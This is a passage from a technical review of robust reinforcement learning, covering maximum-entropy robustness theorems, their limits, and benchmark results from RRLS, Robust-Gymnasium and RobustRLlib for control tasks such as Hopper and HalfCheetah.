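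The pessimistic reward also becomes very small compared with the entropy bonus. Suppose each of 1,000 steps offers a choice between a reward of 10 and a reward of 1, with no effect on later steps. Taking logarithms and dividing by 1,000 turns these rewards into 0.0023 and 0. A MaxEnt policy trained on them picks the better action 50.06% of the time and earns about 5.5 per step. Trained on the original rewards, it would earn almost 10.

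The standard MuJoCo tasks don't meet the theorem's conditions. Their states are continuous and their transitions are deterministic, so the next-state entropy is minus infinity, but the theorem requires it to be finite. A heavier torso changes the next state, so the nominal next state has zero probability under the new dynamics and the divergence is infinite. In some of these tasks, rewards can also be zero or negative, so their logarithm is not always defined.

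Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that their set differs from the KL and H-infinity sets that other robust methods use, and that MaxEnt RL may not be robust over those sets. They present the theorem as a step towards explaining robustness that others had observed in practice. Later work sometimes overstates the result. *Single Agent Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bus Fleet Control* (2025) calls the bound tight and uses it to justify SAC under uncertain dynamics, but the theorem does not show that the bound is tight.

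### A linear system with Gaussian noise

Eysenbach and Levine illustrate their set with a system that has one state variable and one action, both between −10 and 10. The nominal next state has mean $As+Ba$ and standard deviation 1. The adversary shifts the mean by $\beta$ and raises the standard deviation to $\sqrt2$. The reward is $s^2$, so the designer would train on $\frac2T\log|s|$ to protect against these changes.

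To find which shifts the budget allows, let $x$ be the distance of the next state from its nominal mean. The ratio of the two densities is

$$\frac{P_0}{\tilde P}=\sqrt2\,\exp\Big(-\frac{x^2}{2}+\frac{(x-\beta)^2}{4}\Big)=\sqrt2\,\exp\Big(\frac{\beta^2}{2}-\frac{(x+\beta)^2}{4}\Big).$$

Its integral over $x$ is $\sqrt{8\pi}\,e^{\beta^2/2}$, treating the range of states as wide enough to ignore its ends. Integrating over the actions multiplies this by 20. The adversary can therefore use a shift $\beta$ at every step if

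$$\frac{\beta^2}{2}+\frac12\log(8\pi)+\log 20\ \le\ \frac{\epsilon}{T}.$$

The paper has $8\sqrt\pi$ in place of $\sqrt{8\pi}$, which makes the set look smaller than it is. With a budget of 6 per step, the correct formula allows shifts of up to 1.67, while the published one allows only 0.84.

The adversary must increase the noise to keep the integral finite. If both distributions had a standard deviation of 1, the ratio would not shrink in both directions away from the mean, and the integral over an unlimited range of states would be infinite. This would happen even for $\beta=0$, so the set would exclude the nominal environment. With states limited to a range of 20, the unchanged dynamics contribute $\log 400$, or 5.99, per step toward the set's limit, while raising the noise without shifting the mean contributes only 4.61.

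The corrected bound shrinks quickly here too. Even if the policy is uniform over the 20 units of action, a shift of 1 halves the guarantee at every step, so after 10 steps it is less than a thousandth of what it would be with no loss. The example gives the set of allowed changes a simple form, but it doesn't show that training on the pessimistic reward produces a good controller.

### A bound based on state entropy

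Ashlag and colleagues prove a similar theorem for a bonus on the entropy of the states that the policy visits, and they keep the constant $-\epsilon$. Let $d(s)$ be the fraction of time that the policy spends in state $s$ in the nominal environment, and $\tilde d(s)$ the fraction after the change. With $S$ states, their Theorem 3.3 bounds the average reward per step:

$$\min_{\tilde P}\ \mathbb E_{\tilde P}[r_0]\ \ge\ \exp\Big(\mathbb E_{P_0}[\log r_0]+\alpha\big(\mathcal H(d)-\log S\big)-\epsilon\Big).$$

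The adversary may choose any dynamics that satisfy

$$\alpha\log\Big(\frac1S\sum_s\Big(\frac{d(s)}{\tilde d(s)}\Big)^{1/\alpha}\Big)\le\epsilon.$$

Unchanged dynamics now use none of the budget, because every ratio is 1. In the two-step example, a budget of zero gives a bound of 1 per step, or 2 in total, as it should. The set can also include deterministic changes, provided the robot still spends some time in every state it used to visit.

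Suppose a robot spends half its time in a place where the reward is 4 per step and half where it is 1. After the dynamics change, it spends only 10% of its time in the higher-reward place. At $\alpha=1$, the penalty for this change is 1.02, and the bound guarantees a reward of 0.72 per step. The robot's average reward falls from 2.50 to 1.30 per step, so the bound holds but is well below the true value.

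Adding policy entropy with the same coefficient leaves the set unchanged, because the policy chooses actions in the same way before and after the dynamics change, so the ratios depend only on how often it visits each state. The extra term lowers the bound unless the policy's actions are uniform. A lower bound doesn't imply a worse policy, since Ashlag and colleagues don't claim that either bound is tight, and policy entropy often helped in their experiments.

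The intuitive case for state entropy is that it encourages a policy to take different routes. Policy entropy usually varies the actions around one main route, so a wall across that route can stop every attempt. If a policy spreads its time over several good routes and one is blocked, it can still succeed on the others.

State entropy is also harder to measure than the policy's entropy. Ashlag and colleagues estimate it from the distance between each visited state and nearby visited states, and give the agent an extra reward for states far from the rest. If the state has $D$ dimensions, the estimation error shrinks as $n^{-1/D}$ for $n$ trajectories, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for the return or the policy's entropy. Halving the error in Hopper's 11 dimensions would take about 2,000 times as many trajectories, compared with four times as many for the return. Ashlag and colleagues reduce the problem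 by measuring the entropy of only a few features, such as the position of the puck in a pushing task.

Estimating state entropy from too few trajectories can reverse the intended effect. With a single trajectory, the policy maximises the estimate by visiting as many states as possible in one attempt. In a grid of two rows and six columns, it therefore becomes deterministic and always takes the longest route to the goal, instead of spreading its attempts over several short routes. Training with state entropy alone was also unstable, so Ashlag and colleagues added some policy entropy.

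### Why the bonus can't equal a worst case

Improving these bounds can't turn an entropy bonus into the exact worst-case return over changed dynamics. In their Theorem 4.1, Ashlag and colleagues consider any penalty or bonus $\Omega(\pi,P_0)$ that depends only on the policy and the nominal dynamics. Unless $\Omega$ is always zero, no uncertainty set can satisfy

$$\min_{\tilde P}J(\pi;\tilde P,r)=J(\pi;P_0,r)+\Omega(\pi,P_0)$$

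for every reward function $r$.

The proof uses a reward that is the same for every state and action. The return is then the same under all dynamics, so the worst-case return equals the nominal return and $\Omega$ must be zero. Since $\Omega$ doesn't depend on the reward, it must be zero for every other reward too. The two-step check of Theorem 4.2 relies on the same fact.

If every reward doubles, the loss from a given change in the dynamics also doubles, but the entropy bonus stays the same. An exact penalty for uncertain dynamics therefore has to depend on the reward, which is why the one Derman and colleagues derived includes the size of the value function.

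This argument doesn't rule out lower bounds, which only have to stay at or below the worst-case return. If the reward is always 1, for example, every policy earns 1 per step, and a guarantee of at least 0.7 is still true. The bounds in Theorem 3.3 and the corrected Theorem 4.2 can both fall below the true return in this way. The published Theorem 4.2 fails because its bound can exceed the true return. The impossibility result shows only that the objective used in entropy training isn't the exact worst-case return, not that the resulting policies perform badly when the dynamics change.

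### Entropy and unlucky episodes

Entropy can also make a policy's worst episodes much worse even when the dynamics don't change. Ashlag and colleagues prove that for any positive entropy coefficient and any CVaR fraction below 100%, there are problems where the regularised policy's CVaR is arbitrarily far below the ordinary policy's. This holds for both policy entropy and state entropy.

In their construction, the agent chooses between a safe branch and a risky one with almost the same expected return. For example, suppose the safe branch always pays 10, while the risky one pays −1,000 in 10% of cases and about 122 otherwise, for an average of 9.99. An ordinary policy always takes the safe branch, so its average over the worst 10% of episodes is 10. With $\alpha=1$, a MaxEnt policy takes the risky branch almost half the time because the expected returns differ by only 0.01, and its average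 over the worst 10% of episodes is about −492.

The entropy bonus depends on how varied the actions are. Neither it nor the ordinary reinforcement learning objective depends on the spread of returns. If the risky branch were worth 10.01, the ordinary policy would always take it and have a CVaR of −1,000, while the MaxEnt policy's CVaR would be about −498. A designer who cares about bad episodes therefore needs an objective that accounts for them, such as EPOpt's, which trains on the worst episodes.

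### Staying where many actions are safe

Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, study a different way in which entropy can help. They define robustness as avoiding failure, such as a fall, when noise disturbs the actions. An action is safe if the policy can still avoid failure forever afterwards. If a policy takes only safe actions, its entropy in a state satisfies

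$$\mathcal H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\le\log\big(\text{number of safe actions in } s\big).$$

States with few safe actions therefore yield a smaller entropy bonus. This favors policies that avoid those states and earlier states that tend to lead to them.

A grid with a cliff in the middle of its bottom row shows the effect. The agent has four actions in most squares but only three beside the cliff, where a fence blocks the move over the edge. The largest possible entropy bonus there is $\alpha\log3$ instead of $\alpha\log4$. Each step gives a reward of $-1$ until the agent reaches the right-hand column, so the shortest route is best without the bonus. As $\alpha$ rises, the most likely route moves further from the cliff and takes longer. The risk of falling through a random action can't explain this, because the fence makes falling impossible.

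If nothing blocks unsafe actions, the designer can penalise failure instead. A MaxEnt policy gives every action some probability, so no finite penalty makes it completely safe. However, Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty makes each unsafe action as unlikely as the designer wants. Above some finite penalty, a deterministic policy that always takes the MaxEnt policy's most likely action is completely safe.

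The required penalty grows with $\alpha$. If an unsafe action is worth 10 points less than a safe one, it is 0.005% as likely at $\alpha=1$ but 14% as likely at $\alpha=5$. The penalty must also be larger if failure becomes unavoidable long before it happens, because discounting shrinks a penalty that arrives late. Ending the episode at failure adds to the penalty, since the agent then collects no more entropy.

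Massiani and colleagues tested the idea with SAC on modified versions of Pendulum and Hopper. The pendulum started upright and received more reward the closer it leaned to 40 degrees, but its motor was too weak to hold it there. Passing 90 degrees counted as failure and carried a penalty of 90. Hopper kept its normal reward, with an added penalty for falling (500 in the paper's main text, 300 in its list of settings).

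They trained 25 policies for each of ten fixed values of $\alpha$, without external noise. They then ran each policy for 100 episodes, always choosing its most likely action and adding uniform random noise to that action at every step. The table shows the fraction of episodes without a failure. Noise of 2.0 in Pendulum and 1.0 in Hopper is as large as the strongest action the policy can take.

| $\alpha$ | Pendulum, noise 1.0 | Pendulum, noise 1.6 | Pendulum, noise 2.0 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, noise 0.5 | Hopper, noise 1.0 |
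|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.48 |

Higher values of $\alpha$ generally helped, up to a point. In Pendulum, they helped because the policies held the pendulum closer to upright and so further from failure. These policies also earned less reward, since they stayed further from the 40-degree target. In Hopper, the results varied widely between training runs. At $\alpha=0.8$ with the strongest noise, the standard deviation across runs was 0.42, as large as the average.

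Some of the Hopper policies avoided falling by standing still, while others hopped forward more slowly. Standing still counts as success when the measure is survival, even though the task is to move forward. These success rates therefore don't show that entropy preserves the return under noise, and the return without noise fell as $\alpha$ rose.

The reward duality guarantee does not cover the deterministic policies in this test. They do better because training with entropy led them to safer states, so the benefit can persist after the designer removes the randomness. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise against gradually lowering $\alpha$ during training if robustness matters.

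They do not prove that these policies withstand action noise. They do prove that raising $\alpha$ never lowers the policy's total entropy, but that follows from giving entropy more weight. The evidence linking entropy to survival comes from experiments that varied only the action noise. Avoiding dangerous states may also help a hopper with a heavier torso, but the extra weight can change which actions are safe, and the policy learned which states leave many safe actions by training with the nominal torso.

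## Benchmark suites and what they found

Most of the results so far come from researchers testing their own methods on tasks and parameter ranges they chose. Benchmark suites fix the tasks and perturbations in advance, so researchers can compare different methods on the same tests. RRLS (2024), Robust-Gymnasium (2025) and RobustRLlib (2026) do this for robust reinforcement learning. However, they convert returns into scores differently, and the choice of scoring rule can change which method ranks first.

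### How robustness is scored

All three suites run policies under many perturbations and summarize the returns in a few numbers. The mean over a grid of parameter settings estimates average performance, and the minimum estimates the worst-case return. Another kind of test trains an adversary and records the policy's return while the adversary interferes.

Suppose an experimenter runs two hopper policies in four environments.

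| Invented example | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal environment | 3000 | 2500 |
| Heavy torso | 2900 | 2300 |
| Slippery floor | 2900 | 2300 |
| Heavy torso and slippery floor | 600 | 2000 |
| Mean of the four returns | 2350 | 2275 |
| Lowest return when one parameter changes at a time | 2900 | 2300 |
| Lowest of the four returns | 600 | 2000 |
| Mean as a share of the policy's own nominal return | 78% | 91% |

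Policy A has the better mean return and looks much safer than B in a sweep that changes one parameter at a time. But the full grid includes a combination of parameters, missing from that sweep, that makes A fall, so B has the higher minimum return over the grid. B also keeps a larger share of its nominal return, partly because its nominal return is lower. A policy can keep a large share and still be poor, since a robot that stands still in every setting could keep 100% of a low return.

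The minimum is also sensitive to noise. A coarse grid makes a policy look more robust than it is, but running too few episodes per setting has the opposite effect. Suppose a policy's expected return is 2,000 in each of 1,000 environments, and the average over a few test episodes has a standard deviation of 100. The lowest of the 1,000 averages will be about 1,680 by chance alone.

Averaging over tasks with different reward scales also requires normalising the returns. The score is usually a policy's position between a low and a high reference return for each task. If the two references are close together, a small difference in return becomes a large difference in score, and that task can dominate the average.

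### RRLS: worst case against average

*RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) presents the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite, which has six MuJoCo tasks: Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker, InvertedPendulum and HumanoidStandup, in which a humanoid starts on the ground and has to get up. The parameter ranges come from the M2TD3 experiments of Tanabe and colleagues, and the table shows the largest set for each task. RRLS also offers sets of external forces modelled on RARL's.

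| Task | Uncertain parameters and ranges | Nominal values |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | torso mass 0.1–3, front left leg mass 0.01–3, front right leg mass 0.01–3 | 0.33, 0.04, 0.06 |
| HalfCheetah | friction 0.1–4, torso mass 0.1–7, back thigh mass 0.1–3 | 0.4, 6.36, 1.53 |
| Hopper | friction 0.1–3, torso mass 0.1–3, thigh mass 0.1–4 | 1.0, 3.53, 3.93 |
| Walker | friction 0.1–4, torso mass 0.1–5, thigh mass 0.1–6 | 0.7, 3.53, 3.93 |
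| HumanoidStandup | torso mass 0.1–16, right foot mass 0.1–5, left thigh mass 0.1–8 | 8.32, 1.77, 4.53 |
| InvertedPendulum | pole mass 1–31, cart mass 1–11 | 4.90, 9.42 |

These sets are asymmetric around their nominal values. Ant's front left leg can be up to 75 times as heavy as nominal, whereas Hopper's torso is always lighter than nominal, so a Hopper policy trained only in the nominal environment is never tested at the torso mass it trained with.

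RRLS tests policies on a uniform grid of environments over these ranges, and the experimenter can set how finely to divide each range. Zouitine and colleagues ran five methods, all built on TD3, on every task except InvertedPendulum. They trained each method for five million steps with ten random seeds, then ran each trained policy for five episodes in every environment. The next table shows the lowest return over the grid.

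| Worst case | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker | HumanoidStandup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | −124 | −546 | 69 | 114 | 64577 |
| Domain randomisation | 20 | 2211 | 245 | 1318 | 64887 |
| M2TD3 | 2323 | 2032 | 274 | 2214 | 71901 |
| RARL | 960 | −212 | 170 | 360 | 67822 |
| NR-MDP | −745 | −819 | 6 | 16 | 48318 |

The average over the same grid gives a different order.

| Average | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker | HumanoidStandup |
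|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 2600 | 2351 | 733 | 2965 | 100533 |
| Domain randomisation | 7501 | 6170 | 1688 | 4611 | 110940 |
| M2TD3 | 5577 | 4001 | 1193 | 4311 | 109598 |
| RARL | 4651 | 207 | 276 | 2493 | 104765 |
| NR-MDP | 4198 | 1389 | 340 | 1501 | 92972 |

M2TD3 had the best worst-case performance in four of the five tasks, while domain randomisation had the best average performance in all five. Compared with TD3, RARL had better worst-case performance in every task but lower average performance in HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker.

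Given the spread between seeds, M2TD3's worst-case lead over domain randomisation is clear only in Ant. The lead is a little under two standard errors in Walker and less than one in Hopper and HumanoidStandup. Domain randomisation's lead on average is clear in Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper. In Ant, a designer can therefore choose between about 2,300 more points of worst-case return with M2TD3 and about 1,900 more points of average return with domain randomisation. In HalfCheetah, M2TD3 scores about 2,200 points lower on average and no better in the worst case. Zouitine and colleagues suggest that the cheetah's body stays balanced even when its mass or friction changes, so there is little need for caution.

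No method did well in Hopper's worst environment. Even M2TD3's return of 274 is far below the roughly 1,000 that a policy would earn by keeping the robot standing still, so the robot must have fallen early.

RRLS normalises its scores by setting TD3 to 0 and M2TD3 to 1 in each task. Averaged over the tasks, domain randomisation scores 0.52 for the worst case and 1.68 for average performance, while RARL scores 0.33 and −0.30. The size of a unit varies by task, however. One unit of worst-case score equals 204 points of return in Hopper, 2,446 in Ant and 7,324 in HumanoidStandup. The HumanoidStandup unit is less than half the standard deviation of TD3's results, so chance differences between runs strongly affect the scores in that task. NR-MDP's average worst-case score is −0.58, but without HumanoidStandup it would be about −0.18.

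Zouitine and colleagues also tested RARL and NR-MDP against the adversaries each had trained with. In HalfCheetah, NR-MDP earned 10,990 against its adversary and RARL earned −74 against its own. NR-MDP also scored higher in Ant, Hopper and Walker, yet its worst case on the parameter grid was below RARL's in every task. Each policy had faced a different adversary, and Zouitine and colleagues warn against ranking the methods by these returns. A fair comparison would require training new adversaries, with the same powers and budget, against both policies.

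NR-MDP's weak results on the grid also reflect a mismatch between training and testing. Domain randomisation and M2TD3 trained on the same parameter ranges used in the test, while NR-MDP trained only with altered actions, which can't reproduce most changes in mass or friction. RRLS has no maximum-entropy baseline. Zouitine and colleagues write that SAC's entropy regularisation makes it robust, but they did not test this claim.

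### Robust-Gymnasium: many kinds of disturbance

Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, aimed for breadth. Their suite has more than 60 tasks in eleven groups, including the MuJoCo walkers, robot arms, dexterous hands, humanoids and teams of cooperating agents. Disturbances can enter at three points:

- the observation, where the agent receives a false state or a false reward
- the action, which changes before the robot carries it out
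- the environment, where the robot's body or its surroundings change

A disturbance can be random or adversarial, and it can act at every step, at intervals or in particular episodes. Changes to the surroundings include wind, friction and a second robot arm that gets in the way.

The suite distinguishes "in-training" evaluation, where the disturbance is present during both training and testing, from "post-training" evaluation, where it appears only during testing. In-training evaluation measures how well an algorithm learns in a disturbed environment, as in domain randomisation. Only post-training evaluation shows whether a policy copes with conditions it never trained in.

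*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu et al.) tested PPO and SAC on HalfCheetah, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the observed state or the action. Performance fell quickly as the noise grew, and it fell further when the noise appeared only at test time. The main text discusses the two algorithms together, so it doesn't show whether SAC's entropy bonus helped.

OMPO (occupancy-matching policy optimisation) is an algorithm designed for environments whose dynamics shift. Compared with its own results in a stable environment, its performance dropped significantly when gravity and wind varied in Ant, and when torso and foot lengths varied in Hopper. This comparison doesn't show whether OMPO copes better with such changes than an ordinary algorithm.

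Three robust algorithms have been compared directly on two robot-arm tasks: RSC (robust state-confounded SAC), ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries) and DBC (deep bisimulation for control). In one task, the distance to a door and the height of its handle varied together, so a policy could learn to rely on a misleading correlation. RSC learned more stably than the other two. The test favoured RSC because it is designed for misleading correlations, whereas ATLA's adversary falsifies observations.

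Disturbances sometimes improved results. PCRPO, an algorithm for tasks with safety limits, performed better in Walker2d when trained with noise in its actions or safety feedback than when trained without it. This resembles the gains of action-robust DDPG in unperturbed environments, for which extra exploration was a likely cause.

Gu and colleagues also used a large language model as an adversary. It received a description of the task, the current state and the reward, and returned a false state for the policy to act on. In Ant, this lowered PPO's return more than uniform random noise did, and more frequent attacks lowered it further.

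The experiments test different algorithms on different tasks, so their results don't give an overall ranking. The 2024 survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* describes RRLS and Robust-Gymnasium as promising but still new and not widely used.

### RobustRLlib: the broadest comparison so far

According to Chen and colleagues, RRLS and Robust-Gymnasium each evaluated four robust algorithms. Their own suite, RobustRLlib, evaluates 17 robust algorithms and six standard ones. It uses 273 perturbation configurations, each specifying what changes, how, and by how much.

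The main comparison covers 14 robust and six standard algorithms. Eight of the robust algorithms and four of the standard ones are offline, meaning they learn from a fixed dataset. SAC and PPO are the standard online algorithms, and there are six robust online ones:

- DR-SAC, which is SAC with domain randomisation
- RARL-PPO and RARL-TRPO, which train against an adversary that applies forces
- ATLA-PPO, which trains against an adversary that falsifies observations
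- ATLA-SA-PPO, which adds memory and a penalty for reacting strongly to small errors in the observations
- RSC-SAC, which rewrites stored experience to remove misleading correlations

Two different algorithms are called DR-SAC. *DR-SAC* uses the name for distributionally robust soft actor-critic, an offline algorithm that maximises entropy-regularised reward against the worst dynamics in a KL set. RobustRLlib's DR-SAC only randomises the simulator.

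Chen and colleagues trained each algorithm with five random seeds, then froze the policies and ran each one for 20 episodes per condition. The main grid has 220 configurations, half for online and half for offline algorithms. In Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the four severity levels change gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% in either direction. The levels are less comparable in other tasks. In FetchReach, where a robot arm moves to a target, the mildest change in motor strength is a 60% reduction.

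The normalised score for an average return $\bar R$ is

$$S=100\,\frac{\bar R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}.$$

In the three walking tasks, $R_{\min}$ is the return of a random policy and $R_{\max}$ is the return of an expert. Unlike the RRLS references, these two returns don't depend on how the tested methods performed. One point of normalized score equals a difference in return of about 33 in Hopper and 124 in HalfCheetah.

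The overall score averages performance over configurations, physical factors and tasks. Average performance is the criterion on which domain randomisation did best in RRLS. The benchmark changes only one factor at a time, so it can miss harmful combinations. M2TD3, which had the best worst-case performance in RRLS, isn't among the 17 robust algorithms.

### How large the robust methods' lead is

Robust algorithms scored 10.3 points more than standard ones under the mildest shifts, but only 5.1 points more under the most severe. Both groups' scores fell as the shifts grew, so the robust algorithms may have kept a similar relative advantage. For example, if their average score had fallen from 60 to 30, they would have been about 20% ahead under both the mildest and the most severe shifts.

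A robust method's lead over the standard algorithms also reflects the strength of the algorithm it is built on. To isolate the method's own effect, Chen and colleagues compare each method with its base algorithm where they can. The ranges in the table are 95% intervals.

| Type of robust method | Points above its own base algorithm | Points above the average of all six standard algorithms |
|---|---|---|
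| Online, changes the learning rule or data (ATLA, ATLA-SA, RSC) | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 9.5 (7.2 to 11.8) |
| Online, changes the training environment (DR-SAC, RARL) | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 9.6 (7.3 to 11.8) |
| Offline, changes the learning rule | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 2.9 (1.3 to 4.4) |
| Offline, changes the data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 7.6 (4.2 to 11.1) |
| Offline, generates future trajectories | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 9.8 (7.9 to 11.7) |

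For online methods, roughly 60% to 70% of the lead remains after this correction. For offline methods that generate trajectories, about a quarter remains, and the interval includes zero. The intervals reflect variation between training seeds, so they don't show how much the results would change with different tasks.

The individual overall scores of SAC, PPO, DR-SAC, RARL-PPO and RARL-TRPO appear only in charts. The table's figure of 6.6 is the average of DR-SAC's gain over SAC and RARL-PPO's gain over PPO, so the two gains add up to about 13 points, but the split could be very uneven. RARL-TRPO is left out of this average because there is no plain TRPO to compare it with.

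Two of the three methods in the first row are built on PPO and the third on SAC. The difference between the two columns implies that plain PPO and SAC, weighted two to one, scored about 4 points above the average of the six standard algorithms. This isn't evidence that entropy helps, since the other four algorithms are offline and PPO has the larger weight.

Which of the two base algorithms scores higher depends on the task. Methods that reuse old experience (SAC and its variants, in the online group) generally scored higher in the three walking tasks, while methods based on PPO and TRPO did better in a point maze and in car racing. Chen and colleagues suggest that the walking tasks give frequent rewards, so stored experience stays informative through many updates. This is at least as plausible an explanation for SAC's strength there as its entropy bonus.

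### Which method handles which shift

Another set of 44 configurations, all on Hopper, tests each kind of shift separately.

| Shift | Tests | Best online method |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | weak, fading or fluctuating motors, 60-newton pushes, random changes to the state | DR-SAC |
| Latency | observations up to 16 milliseconds late, actions one step late | DR-SAC |
| Observations | sensor noise, adversarial errors | ATLA-SA-PPO |
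| Actions | noise, a constant offset, an adversary opposing the action | ATLA-SA-PPO |

What a method was designed for didn't reliably predict where it would perform best. ATLA-SA-PPO was trained against false observations but also performed best when actions were changed, and DR-SAC performed best under latency even though it wasn't trained with delays.

DR-SAC's lead on dynamics is less surprising, because its training resembled the tests. The training varied motor strength by up to 10%, along with gravity and body shape. Three of the five dynamics tests change motor strength, and the main grid changes the same three factors in the walking tasks, where the mildest level lies exactly at the ends of DR-SAC's training ranges. RARL's training did not match its tests this way. In Hopper, its adversary could push the foot with at most 5 newtons, whereas the test pushed the torso with 60.

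Chen and colleagues then tested two algorithms under several shifts at once. They call ATLA-SA-PPO their strongest online robust algorithm and RORL, which smooths the policy and value estimates around each observed state, the strongest offline one. The Hopper test combined changes in friction, mass and motor strength with pushes of 119 newtons, noisy torques and actions delayed by one or two steps. The other test used Pusher, a task in which a robot arm pushes an object to a target, and changed the physics, sensors, timing and target position.

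Both algorithms fell below half of their nominal score under the combined shifts, which lowered scores more than any single shift did. Changed dynamics lowered scores the most in both tasks. Latency alone reduced the score by about two-thirds in Hopper, where a late action can cause a fall, while moving the target reduced it by about a quarter in Pusher.

The combined test didn't include DR-SAC, the best method for changed dynamics, so these results don't show how it would have done. Both algorithms tested are designed to handle errors in observations. The Pusher settings were also extreme, with joint damping up to 1,800 times its nominal value, and some may be too hard for any policy.

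Methods with the same success rate can differ in safety. In one experiment, a robot arm opened a drawer under conditions outside the training ranges. PPO with domain randomisation matched the 99.6% success rate of SPiDR, a method also designed to meet a safety limit. But SPiDR kept the strain on the arm's joints within the limit in 84% of episodes, while PPO with domain randomisation never did.

The other experiment used a vision-language-action model, which controls a robot from camera images and text instructions. The model kept 95% of its nominal performance under the largest change in gravity but only 33% under the strongest image blur. Brightening the images changed them about seven times as much as the blur did but barely reduced performance, so the size of a perturbation is a poor guide to its effect. The score measured how closely the robot's joint movements matched a recorded demonstration,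 not whether the robot completed the task.

### Unequal training and other confounds

RobustRLlib uses one test grid for all the online methods, but it doesn't give them equal training.

| Method | Base algorithm | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | – | 1 million |
| DR-SAC, RSC-SAC | SAC | 1 million |
| PPO | – | 2 million |
| RARL-PPO, RARL-TRPO | PPO, TRPO | 2 million |
| ATLA-PPO, ATLA-SA-PPO | PPO | about 5 million |

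Chen and colleagues give PPO more steps than SAC because it learns less from each one. On Walker2d, PPO's 2 million steps took 0.8 hours, while SAC's 1 million took 1.6. Comparing the two at equal steps would therefore favour SAC, comparing them at equal computing time would favour PPO, and neither is obviously the fair choice.

The extra training for ATLA and ATLA-SA is harder to discount. Chen and colleagues kept the training budgets from the original ATLA experiments, which gave PPO the same 2 million steps. But ATLA-SA-PPO has 2.5 times as much training as PPO, its base algorithm, and a recurrent network with a 100-step history, which plain PPO lacks. Its lead on observations and actions could come from the adversary, the memory or the longer training. Testing PPO with the same memory and 5 million steps would help separate these effects.

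For similar reasons, comparing SAC with PPO provides little evidence about the effect of entropy. PPO ran without an entropy bonus, but the two algorithms also differ in their use of old experience, training steps and network sizes. In the state-based tasks, PPO's hidden layers have 64 units and SAC's have 256.

Chen and colleagues also did not vary the strength of SAC's entropy bonus. SAC and DR-SAC both tune the entropy coefficient automatically, so it can differ between tasks and change over time. Randomised physics may lead DR-SAC to a different coefficient from plain SAC's, and the gap between the two would then reflect that difference as well as the direct effect of randomisation. Isolating the effect of entropy would require running SAC with several fixed coefficients, including zero, and keeping everything else unchanged.

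The reward tests are limited in a different way because they corrupt the reward only during training. Chen and colleagues either added errors or held rewards back and released them together every 4 to 64 steps, then scored the policies on the nominal task. They reasoned that a changed reward can't alter a frozen policy's actions, but it can alter the policy's return, which is what the duality theorem for MaxEnt RL concerns. RobustRLlib's reward tests measure whether an algorithm can learn from bad feedback, so even a good result for SAC would not confirm the theorem.

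## Whether entropy-regularised methods match dedicated robust methods

RobustRLlib runs SAC alongside robust methods but never varies the strength of SAC's entropy bonus. Eysenbach and Levine varied it in the 2021 paper that also contains their theorems. They compared MaxEnt RL alone to two methods designed for robustness. Their result is the main experimental support for the claim that MaxEnt RL is robust enough by itself.

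### The test with changed masses

Eysenbach and Levine reused the tasks on which Tessler and colleagues had tested action-robust training, including HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. They compared five learners:

- MaxEnt RL with an entropy coefficient of 0.0001
- MaxEnt RL with a large entropy coefficient
- the PR-MDP, whose adversary sometimes replaces the policy's action
- the NR-MDP, whose adversary blends its action with the policy's
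- DDPG, the base algorithm of the PR-MDP and the NR-MDP

All five methods trained at the nominal mass. Eysenbach and Levine then changed the mass and averaged each final policy's return over 30 episodes, using five random seeds per method. They concluded that MaxEnt RL with a large coefficient is "at least competitive, if not better" than the two robust methods. They show the returns only as curves, so the size of any lead is hard to judge.

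They conclude that MaxEnt RL is simpler because it needs no adversary, but they don't call it the best robust method available. They also stress that only relatively large entropy coefficients give robustness. SAC's automatic tuning may settle on a value that is too small, so a good result with a large coefficient is weak evidence about SAC with its default settings.

The two robust methods may also be easy to match. In RRLS, the NR-MDP had a lower worst-case return than plain TD3 on every task, while domain randomisation had a higher one. The 2021 test included neither domain randomisation nor M2TD3, which came out a year later.

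Each point on the curves is an average over episodes at one mass, so a method can perform better at most masses and still have lower worst-case performance. The test also left out combinations of mass and friction.

### SAC or its entropy bonus

The MaxEnt learner and its rivals differed in more than entropy. SAC is newer than DDPG, trains two critics instead of one, and had wider networks in this experiment. To check whether these differences explained the result, Eysenbach and Levine tried three changes to the PR-MDP and the NR-MDP, one at a time:

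- widening every network to 256 units, the size that the MaxEnt learner used
- adding a second critic and using the lower estimate, as TD3 does
- raising the exploration noise from 0.2 to 1.0

None of the changes helped much overall. The one exception was in Hopper, where wider networks alone made the PR-MDP the best method, ahead of MaxEnt RL, at the masses furthest above nominal.

Adding a second critic generally made the robust methods worse. Eysenbach and Levine suspect that it weakened the adversary, which looks for actions with low values. The lower of the two critics' estimates may exaggerate the damage an action would do, so the adversary can end up choosing actions that do little harm. Giving the adversary the higher estimate might be a fairer test. Until someone runs that test, the second critic remains a possible reason for SAC's good results.

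Comparing the two entropy coefficients avoids these problems because both learners use the same algorithm. If the learner with the large coefficient does better under changed masses, the entropy bonus must be responsible in some way. But the bonus also affects exploration, because SAC explores through the randomness of its own policy. With a coefficient of 0.0001, that policy may become almost deterministic early in training. The learner would then collect less varied data and might learn a worse gait, which could score lower at every mass, including the nominal one.

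### Obstacles, a moved puck and a moved hole

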